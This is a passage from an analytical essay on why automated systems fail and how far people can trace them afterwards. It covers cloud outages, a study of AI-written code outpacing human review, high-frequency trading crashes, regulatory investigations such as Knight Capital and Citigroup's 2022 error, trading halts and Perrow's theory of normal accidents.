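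The Cloudflare figures start from 11:28, when Cloudflare's timeline lists the first customer errors, 23 minutes after the database change. Elsewhere in the same report, Cloudflare says the failures began at 11:20. Its last services recovered at 17:06. At AWS, the addresses disappeared as soon as the Enactor deleted the plan, shortly after the first delays.

By Schliesser's standard, both systems were opaque to the people who had to act, since they couldn't survey the relevant steps in time. Both were also traceable, because engineers later reconstructed the order of events to the minute. Each explanation takes a page or two and requires no advanced knowledge, but its reader has a large advantage because someone has already picked out four or five relevant rules from the many thousands in the system.

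Understanding one outage also didn't prevent the next. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks, notes that Cloudflare had another on 5 December.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

A routine change set off Cloudflare's outage within half an hour, so how fast people change a system may matter as much as its size. AI tools have recently made writing code much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The measure was *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

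| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before the target, it had 310 by April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Of these pull requests, the number that got a written comment from a human rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that got none rose from 61 to about 245. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

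By Xia's figure, developers spend 58% of their time understanding code. Making everything else instantaneous would therefore multiply their output by at most 1/0.58, or about 1.7. This company's developers more than doubled their pull requests, so they probably spent less time understanding each change, unless AI also helped them understand code faster. The comparison is rough because the two groups of developers are different and a pull request isn't a fixed amount of work.

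The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. But they warn that these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and that the company may have used AI for safer changes. The results come from one company with unusually favourable conditions, and developers chose when to adopt the AI tools.

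Still, this is evidence against a simple link between reading and reliability. People examined a much smaller share of the code for months, and the available measures of failure barely changed. A shortage of readers might matter more later, when someone has to diagnose an outage in code nobody has studied, but He and colleagues did not measure how long diagnosis took.

Review of AI-written code varies a lot in open-source projects. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review, and 67.5% came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Contributors with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written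 code. Both findings could be true if reviewers skip many AI-written changes but look harder at the ones they do examine.

### What the records leave out

Operators publish reports on only a small fraction of the events in their systems. AWS promises one when an event has a broad and significant impact on customers and meets a further condition, such as disrupting a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. As of July 2026, the most recent event on its list was the October 2025 outage.

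We can't tell from reports chosen in this way how often sensible rules combine badly. DynamoDB's software maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and AWS hasn't said how many updates succeeded before the one that failed. The same rules may have worked together correctly millions of times. To work out how often they fail, we would need to know the number of successes as well as the number of outages.

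The record also omits near misses. An Enactor could have replaced a new plan with an old one many times before. If no clean-up was running then, the next plan would soon have corrected the mistake, and customers might never have noticed. The lack of earlier reports therefore doesn't show that the rules had worked well together until October 2025.

Operators also have reasons to present an outage as an unlikely accident that they now understand. AWS calls the interaction between the two Enactors unlikely but gives no probability. Outside researchers could estimate it if they had records of how often Enactors fell far behind and how often a clean-up began while another Enactor was still applying an old plan.

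## Statistical studies of fast automated trading

Stock exchanges log every message they receive, including those that arrive too late to have any effect. Researchers with access to these logs can therefore count near misses and ordinary cases as well as accidents, whereas cloud companies leave near misses out of their outage reports.

### Order books and races

An *order book* is an exchange's list of unfilled orders to buy or sell a share, each with a price and a quantity. If a new buyer offers at least the lowest asking price, the exchange makes a trade at that asking price, and the same works in reverse for sellers. The exchange fills the orders with the best prices first, and fills older orders first when prices are equal. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, guess that most computer science undergraduates could program these rules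 after a semester or two.

A *trading algorithm* is a program that decides which orders to send and which to cancel. The fastest ones compete over microseconds (millionths of a second). A chess grandmaster needs about 650,000 microseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, according to *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012).

Suppose a program is offering shares at £10.01 when a price change in another market makes them worth £10.03. Other programs try to buy at £10.01 while the first program tries to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so a sale at £10.01 goes through only if the exchange handles a buy order before the cancellation.

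Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race. Aquilina and colleagues used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. A UK regulator had obtained the messages with its legal powers, and they covered 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders went for the same price within a window of at most 500 microseconds, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

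Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The median gap between the winner and the first loser was 46 microseconds, and the most common gap was between five and ten microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of a share's trading day but accounted for 22% of the volume traded. The average race was worth about £2. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come close enough together to count.

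Any one of these races is easy to explain and can be traced in the log. But the 100 shares together produce nearly 54,000 races a day, and checking each for one minute would take an auditor 37 days without a break. Even someone who has read every program involved would find it hard to predict who wins a race. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange *after* the first losing one, because the exchange's entry computers vary slightly in how quickly they pass messages on.

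### Price spikes too short for people to react to

Races are routine, and most move the price very little. In 2010 the data firm Nanex drew attention to more alarming events, which it called *mini flash crashes*. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* puts their frequency at about a dozen a day in the US stock market.

Johnson and colleagues, who included Nanex's founder, counted 18,520 sudden price falls and rises ("spikes") between 2006 and 2011. They counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds.

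Johnson and colleagues then examined the distribution of these events' sizes. A *power law*, in which doubling the size makes an event rarer by a constant factor, fits the events that lasted longer than a second, but the fit worsens as shorter events are added. It starts to worsen at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises, close to the time people need to notice something and react. They inferred that markets enter an "all-machine phase" below about a second. Their 2013 journal article made the same argument to a wider audience.

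Johnson and colleagues argue that very fast programs have to be simple, so they end up using the same few rules and cause sudden price jumps. They support this with a model in which each trader picks rules that turn the last *m* price movements into a decision to buy or sell. The model has 2^(m+1) distinct rules. If 100 traders look back ten movements, there are 2,048 rules and traders seldom share one. If they look back only two, there are eight rules, so 12 or 13 traders share each on average and tend to buy or sell together.

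If they are right, making each rule shorter and easier to read could make the market as a whole more erratic. But their data contain prices and not the programs' rules, so they couldn't check how many programs were following the same rule. They acknowledge that ruling out other explanations may require data on who made the trades.

### One order can be enough

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) proposed a much more mundane explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They used Nanex's definition and studied 5,140 events from four turbulent months, equal to more than a quarter of Johnson's total.

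Under US rules, an exchange generally can't fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange. A trader in a hurry can use an *intermarket sweep order*, taking the best prices elsewhere while simultaneously telling one exchange to fill the rest of the order without checking the others.

Suppose buyers on exchange A want 100 shares at $20.00, another 100 at $19.98, and so on in two-cent steps down to $19.80. On exchange B, buyers want 100 shares at $20.00 and 5,000 at $19.99. A trader sells 100 shares on B and 1,100 on A. The sale on A fills the buyers' orders from the highest price to the lowest, so the price there falls ten times in a row, by 1% in total, within milliseconds. This meets the definition of a mini flash crash, though only one trader has acted. The trader gets an average of $19.90 on A, while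 B's buyers would have paid $19.99 for all 1,100 shares.

Each rule makes sense on its own, since one protects investors from bad prices and the other lets them trade quickly. Protecting every price on every exchange would prevent the crash in the example, but Golub and colleagues think it would be extremely costly and complex. Orders further down the order book might also disappear before anyone could reach them.

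Golub and colleagues found that 68% of the events fitted the pattern of a sweep order. Another 5% fitted a similar pattern, in which an exchange sends part of an ordinary order elsewhere and fills the rest itself, and 28% fitted neither. Sweep orders made up 87% of the trades in the average event. They cite a study that found sweep orders made up 32% of volume during the much larger crash of 6 May 2010.

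Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because spikes were about as common as crashes, whereas a rule such as the restriction on selling into a falling market affects only falls. Their argument doesn't count against sweep orders as a cause, because traders can use them to buy as well as to sell.

However, the label on a trade identifies the type of order, not the sender. Several programs reacting to each other could all have used sweep orders. Golub and colleagues acknowledge that they are speculating when they attribute the events to high-frequency traders.

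### Large orders and thin order books

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested whether a single order caused most of the price change. For each event, they found the largest single jump in the best available price. They attributed a jump of at least 0.5% to one order in 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes. That jump alone met the 0.8% threshold in 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes. They concluded that most of these events didn't require a feedback loop between machines, because a person could have placed such an order.

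Their timestamps were precise only to the second, a serious weakness in a study of events this short. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the work with millisecond timestamps for 2014 and nanosecond timestamps for 2021, and again found that large single jumps were common.

| Study | Shares and period | Time limit | Events | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
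| Johnson and colleagues | many US shares, 2006–2011 | 1.5 seconds | 18,520 | crowding among fast programs |
| Golub and colleagues | US shares, four months of 2008 and 2010 | 1.5 seconds | 5,140 | sweep orders and the rules on best prices |
| Braun and colleagues | S&P 500 shares, 2007–2008 | 2 seconds | 5,529 | large single orders |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 heavily traded US shares, 2014 | 1.5 seconds | 526 | thin order books |
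| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 heavily traded US shares, 2021 | 1.5 seconds | 1,461 | thin order books |

The rise from 526 to 1,461 is weak evidence of a trend, because a third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January. Nearly all of those were in American Airlines stock, during a wave of forced buying by investors who had bet on falling prices.

Henrichs and colleagues found that the biggest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. Both findings suggest that the order book was already thin. Braun and colleagues had found a similar pattern in two shares. Goldman Sachs, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple, whose book was densely filled, had nine. This difference comes from the state of the book when the order arrived, not from the rules for matching orders.

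The evidence is stronger for large orders meeting thin order books than for a distinct all-machine phase. Such orders might even explain the change in the distribution of sizes that Johnson reported. A sweep through one book ends within milliseconds and can go no further than the orders in it, while a fall lasting over a second probably involves several traders. None of these studies tested this explanation of the change directly.

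Feedback between programs could still explain some of the events that no single order dominates. It could also explain why some order books were thin, if programs cancelled their orders in response to each other. Henrichs and colleagues suspect cancellations but lacked the full order-book data to track them. They conclude that interactions between fast traders don't appear to be responsible, which seems too strong for data that don't identify the traders. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021), by contrast, cites the earlier literature as evidence of positive feedback in crashes of different sizes.

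### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses at the same time. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a fall that large would happen on fewer than one day in 10^137, so his remark mostly shows that the bank's model of the market was wrong.

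Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, investigated whether funds with similar holdings had been selling them together. In an earlier paper with the same main title, they had simulated a trading rule from academic work published in 1990. The rule is to buy yesterday's losers and sell yesterday's winners, in the hope that prices have overreacted. With N shares, the position in each is proportional to −(r − r̄)/N, where r is the share's return yesterday and r̄ is yesterday's average return across all N shares.

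This example applies the rule to three invented shares, with £10 million on each side. Selling a share *short* means borrowing it and selling it, hoping to buy it back for less.

| | Share A | Share B | Share C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's return | +5% | +2% | −4% | average +1% |
| Return minus the average | +4% | +1% | −5% | 0 |
| Today's position | short £8m | short £2m | buy £10m | |
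| Return on an ordinary day | −0.5% | 0% | +0.5% | |
| Profit | £40,000 | £0 | £50,000 | £90,000 |
| Return if a similar fund is selling up | +2% | +1% | −3% | |
| Profit | −£160,000 | −£20,000 | −£300,000 | −£480,000 |

In the last two rows, another fund with the same positions needs cash, so it closes them by selling C and buying back A and B. This moves all three prices against our fund. If our fund has £2.5 million of its own money and has borrowed the rest, it loses 19% of its capital in a day. Its lenders may then make it sell too, which causes losses at the next fund with the same positions.

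The rule also makes things worse the next morning. A and B have risen and C has fallen, so the fund again has to short A and B and buy C. The formula doesn't distinguish a forced sale from an ordinary overreaction, so the fund will do well if the selling has stopped and badly if it hasn't.

Memorising the formula would not help, because the missing fact is how much money other funds had in the same positions. That is part of the market's state, and each fund could see only its own positions.

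Khandani and Lo's findings fit this account. A simple market-making rule they simulated lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after it, which suggests a temporary disturbance rather than a rule that had stopped working. They also used transaction data to date two bouts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. Both lasted long enough for people to step in, so speed can't have been the main obstacle.

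The evidence is indirect, though. Khandani and Lo inferred the selling from simulated portfolios and market data, without access to the funds' holdings, and they call their conclusions conjectures. Funds also tend to keep their rules secret, so both the rules and the positions were hidden in the real market. The simulation separates the two better than the history does, because in it a fully known rule fails for reasons outside the rule.

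Publishing everyone's positions would probably have helped, because managers could have seen how crowded the trade was. But they would still have had to guess who would sell first, just as a full list of contracts doesn't always determine which bank in a debt network will fail.

### What prices reveal about traders

Market data are good evidence about behaviour. They can show that a price fell 1% in 25 milliseconds, too fast for a person to have seen the fall begin and decided to join in. Data that include traders' identities can also show who acts. In the London data, for example, six firms won 82% of the races.

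The trades don't show what those firms understood. The sweep through exchange A in the example would look the same whether the trader knowingly accepted bad prices for speed, typed an extra zero, or ran a program whose author never considered a thin book. Golub and colleagues argue that anyone who sends a sweep order is well aware of the risk, because the order includes a price limit. But a program can fill in that limit by default without anyone looking at it.

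A crash's short duration also doesn't show whether anyone expected or understood it. Nobody can follow a 25-millisecond crash while it happens, but a programmer may have foreseen it months earlier, and an analyst can explain it the next day. To find out what a trader expected, someone has to read the program and the instructions its owners gave it, and then ask the owners.

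## Official investigations of trading failures

Financial regulators can reconstruct a trading failure because they have the power to demand a firm's code, e-mails and trading records and to question its staff. Between 2010 and 2022 they investigated four failures in particular detail. We can compare how long each took to reconstruct and whether people then agreed about its cause.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

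On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies.

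A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against further falls in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The CFTC says large investors choose programs of this type from a drop-down menu in a few clicks.

Selling a small share of the trading volume should barely move the price, provided that high volume means there are many buyers. Suppose a program is set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has arrived. The SEC and CFTC staff concluded that something similar happened on 6 May 2010, and compared the trading between programs to a game of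 hot potato.

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up holding only about 200 more. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. |
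| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover. |
| about 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The fall spread to the stock market because some traders bought cheap E-mini contracts and sold the matching shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop after unusually large price moves so that staff could check the data. Stopping is prudent for one firm, but when many stopped at once, most of the buyers left the market.

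Some of the remaining offers were "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent. Dealers who had promised to always name a price posted these to meet that promise, without expecting anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from their values a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

### Disagreement about the cause

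The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) 12 days after the crash. Staff still had not identified the exact causes when they presented their work on 24 May, according to a *Special Report* (2010) by FIA, an industry association. Their final account of the half-hour event is dated 30 September, nearly five months after it happened.

The official investigation didn't settle the matter. By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, so it sold the other 40,000 while the price was mostly rising. CME Group, which owns the exchange, made this point in the fund manager's defence and added that the order was a small part of the day's volume. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the "hot potato" account didn't convince everyone in the industry. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, disagreed with those who saw a flaw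 in the whole market. He considered the sale just an inopportune order that could have happened to anyone.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. During the 13 minutes of decline, investors with a lasting reason to sell sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while those with a lasting reason to buy took only about 50,000, leaving about 30,000 for others to hold. The 16 accounts that the researchers classed as high-frequency traders made almost a third of the day's trades, but they rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts in total. Other traders took the rest only at much lower prices.

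Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell, and concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash. This can be reconciled with the official account, because a rule that is harmless on most days can still make a crash worse in a market with few buyers. Someone who had studied those 16 programs on an ordinary day would have seen nothing wrong.

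In 2019 Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen proposed another mechanism for the crash. Traders normally keep the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that holds the same 500 companies, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in both. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this activity broke down around the time of the crash, which left the E-mini seller with fewer buyers, though they call their evidence suggestive.

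In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao at the request of the US authorities. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program for *spoofing*, which means placing large orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, his orders at times made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders, and that he modified them more than 19,000 times. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

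His guilty plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash. According to the CFTC, he turned the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. In 2017 Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin analysed the order book and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have been the cause. The official 2010 account didn't mention him, although the exchange had a record of every order he sent. An anonymous trader later noticed the pattern while studying data from that day. The records needed to trace the crash had existed all along, but they were so large that investigators could miss orders making up a fifth of one side of the order book.

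### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to exchanges, bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes. The main source is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

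The router split each customer's order into smaller ones. One of its functions, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the order was complete. Over nine years, several reasonable-looking decisions made Power Peg dangerous.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step to another part of the router. They didn't test Power Peg again, since nobody used it. Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop.
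3. In July 2012 engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. They reused a flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, so the flag would have only one meaning.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the same flag started Power Peg. If a customer ordered 200 shares, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customer had them, because it received no signal that the order had been filled. The router turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

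Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Undoing the latest change is a standard first response, but the old code was still on those servers and the orders still carried the flag, so all eight servers were now running Power Peg.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million, and its trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%.

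Knight's engineers could read every line of this code, but reading the new code would have revealed nothing wrong with it, because the fault was that one server ran different code from the other seven. In Creel's terms, they had structural transparency but lacked run transparency, because they didn't know which program was running on the eighth server.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. To understand the error, a reader would also have had to know about Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

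The SEC found that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Such a control could have stopped the trading even if no one understood Power Peg.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries, which investors trade among themselves. A bond's *yield* is the annual return a buyer would get at its current price, so the yield falls when the price rises. Yields usually move by a few *basis points* a day. A basis point is 0.01 of a percentage point.

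On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell from 2.02% to 1.86% between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., then rose back to 1.99% by 9:45. There was no important news in those 12 minutes. Five US agencies investigated and reported their findings in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). Their staff could identify the traders on the main electronic markets and reconstruct the order books to the millisecond or better. They compared that day with 16 others, four of them also volatile.

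| Possible cause | What the staff found |
|---|---|
| Bad economic news | Weak retail sales figures came out at 8:30, an hour before. A surprise of that size normally lowers the yield by about two basis points. |
| One huge or mistaken order | Two large buy orders arrived at 9:33 and 9:34, but orders of similar size are common on other days and rarely move prices much. |
| Investors changing their positions | Positions changed a lot after 8:30, but only modestly during the 12 minutes. |
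| Traders buying to cover what they had just sold | Most of the fast trading firms' aggressive buying increased their positions instead of reducing them. |
| A thin order book | The amount on offer was about 20% of its usual level, but it had been shrinking for an hour. |
| Delays at the futures exchange | Processing slowed just before 9:33 because of cancelled orders. Nobody knows whether this mattered. |

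A simpler explanation for the reversal at 9:39 may be that traders reacted to large sell orders coming into view. Futures traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the order book. As the price rose, some large sell orders waiting at higher prices became visible, and the price turned at about the same time. Most of those orders never traded because the price didn't reach them. If traders reacted to seeing them, the reversal depended on how many price levels the exchange chose to display. The staff's only evidence for this explanation was the timing.

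Investigators found no single cause for the event as a whole. Five months after it, regulators were still unsure what to make of it, according to Business Insider's *There are still a lot of unanswered questions* (2015). The joint findings, published after nine months, were still preliminary.

The staff described their data as an incomplete snapshot, so we shouldn't conclude that complete records failed to explain the event. The data left out interest rate swaps, options, and trades between dealers and their customers, and the cause could have been in one of those markets. The data included the orders that trading programs sent, but not the rules that produced them.

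The event may also have had no single cause. A thin order book, a rising price and programs that buy when prices rise might each have been harmless alone. Their combination would explain the event if someone could show that the yield would have stayed steady without one of them. The staff made no such claim, so the 12 minutes remain partly traceable but poorly understood.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

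The fourth case occurred on 2 May 2022, when a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The ordering system accepted either the value of the sale or the number of index units to sell. The trader entered the value in the field for units, which created an order to sell 58 million units at about $7,700 each, worth $444 billion in total.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system showed the trader a pop-up with 711 warnings at 8:56 a.m., of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which nobody at the desk could override, and they removed $248 billion from the order. The trader dismissed the other warnings in one step, then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that showed the order's remaining value as about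 $196 billion.

The order went to an algorithm that splits sales over the whole day. Further controls blocked or suspended most of the order, but the algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Meanwhile, Citigroup enquired internally and checked news services to find out why prices were moving. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million.

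The people monitoring for such mistakes also missed it. The team that monitored the desk was on leave, and its replacements didn't pass on 284 alerts. Another team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts it was supposed to show. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

Each of the 711 warnings could probably be read in a few seconds, but reading them all at five seconds each would have taken about an hour. A single warning about the total would have been more useful. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total since 2013, but the London desk had none.

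The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time but had never tested how an order would flow through several of them. The PRA said such a test could have exposed gaps between the controls, a finding directly relevant to systems made of readable parts.

### Time to explanation

| | 6 May 2010 | Knight | Treasuries | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
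| Duration | about 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Time to the main official account | 5 months | 14 months | 9 months | 2 years |
| Did anyone know each rule? | Only its owner | Yes, though staff had lost track of some old code | Exchange rules were public, trading programs were not | Yes, inside Citigroup |
| Main sense of transparency that failed | Predictable | Predictable, then surveyable | Understandable | Surveyable |

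The dates of the official accounts are a poor guide to how hard each case was to understand. The two slowest accounts are legal settlements, and lawyers have to negotiate penalties as well as establish facts. Knight publicly blamed its new software the day after the accident, and Citigroup's trader understood the mistake within 14 minutes.

Whether people agreed about the cause seems to depend more on how many organisations were involved. Knight and Citigroup each owned the faulty system and had all the important records, and there has been little dispute about either case. The 2010 crash and the Treasury event each involved many firms, none of which could see the others' programs. Researchers have added explanations for the crash without discarding the old ones, and investigators never settled on an explanation for the Treasury event.

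Four large failures can't establish a rule, and firms that settle have little reason to keep arguing. Still, the pattern is consistent with interconnection making a failure harder to explain than size or speed does. Knight's router made millions of trades, much faster than its staff could follow, yet those trades can be explained in four steps.

### Trading halts and price bands

Since regulators can't foresee every bad combination of programs, many of their remedies limit the damage instead. The simplest is a *trading halt*, or circuit breaker, which stops trading for a set time after a large price move.

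The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 is the best-known example. CME Group (2010) credited it with giving people and programs time to enter new orders, and urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. Nobody could diagnose the crash in five seconds, so a halt can help even if nobody understands what went wrong, as long as there are buyers who would come forward if given time.

In the US share market, the SEC first tried five-minute pauses for individual shares and then, from 2013, *price bands*. For most large companies, the band reaches 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A single order that sweeps through a thin order book now stops at $95 and can no longer trade at one cent. Separate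 rules stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, and close it for the rest of the day if the fall reaches 20%.

It is hard to tell how much trading halts help, because they happen only when prices are already moving violently. In December 2018, CME paused trading in share index futures several times, for ten seconds each, and claimed that the pauses prevented even larger falls (investingLive, *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures*, 2018). This may be true, but CME gave no comparison with a similar day without pauses, and an exchange has an interest in defending its own controls.

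Halts can also backfire, at least in theory. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a model published in 2024, in which a circuit breaker raises volatility as the price nears the limit.

A rule that China's stock exchanges introduced in January 2016 appears to be an example. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on the first trading day. Three days later, the market reopened after the first halt and hit the 7% limit almost at once, less than half an hour after the start of the day. Officials suspended the rule that evening. The two limits were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell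 after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

The US rules have a wider gap between limits, from 7% to 13%. They halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market never fell as far as the second limit. A working group that included the exchanges studied those days and found no significant magnet effect. The contrast with China suggests that the choice of limits matters, although the two markets differed in many other ways.

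Halts can also interact. On 24 August 2015, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts in 471 US shares and funds. Many were funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders value such a fund from the prices of its shares, so they couldn't be sure of its value when some of those shares had stopped trading or not yet opened. Many traders stopped offering to buy, and fund prices fell far below the value of the shares inside, which set off more halts. The rule for each share was clear and had worked well on most days.

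Limits inside a firm avoid this problem because they stop only one participant. A cap on Knight's total position or a block on Citigroup's total order would have needed no information about the rest of the market. The PRA calls a block on the total order the primary way to prevent mistakes like Citigroup's. The SEC had required brokers to have controls of this sort since 2011, and Knight paid $12 million in the first case under that rule (SEC 2013). Knight lacked the required controls even though its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule. The staff hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

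### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The other main remedy is meant to make trading traceable again. To reconstruct the crash in 2010, US regulators had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers, whose formats and clocks differed. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and share options. Each record identifies the broker and, through a code, the customer.

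The Consolidated Audit Trail took much longer and cost much more than planned. The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in 2020. Bidders for the contract had expected running costs of at most about $55 million a year, but the 2025 budget was close to $250 million. Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order dividing the costs between them. Opponents also object to a government database of people's investments, and earlier in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

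The trail probably makes some investigations much faster, but it would have been of limited help in the four cases here. It doesn't cover futures, where the 2010 crash began, or Treasuries, though brokers have had to report their Treasury trades to a separate system since 2017. For Knight, it would have shown one broker sending millions of orders within minutes, but not the reason for them, which was on Knight's eighth server. It wouldn't have recorded Citigroup's mistake, which happened in Europe.

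Investigators could have found Sarao's 19,000 changes in a database like this, but only if they had thought to look for that pattern, which in his case seems to have been the harder part. They would still have needed other evidence that he never meant to trade.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Some scholars would have expected failures like these. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine *complex interaction* with *tight coupling*. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people can't intervene in time.

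Perrow's dangerous group included only systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling. A university has complex interactions, but a mistake in one department takes months to affect another, so people can correct it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways that engineers can foresee. Perrow put nuclear power plants in the dangerous group and based much of his argument on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined to mislead the operators. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

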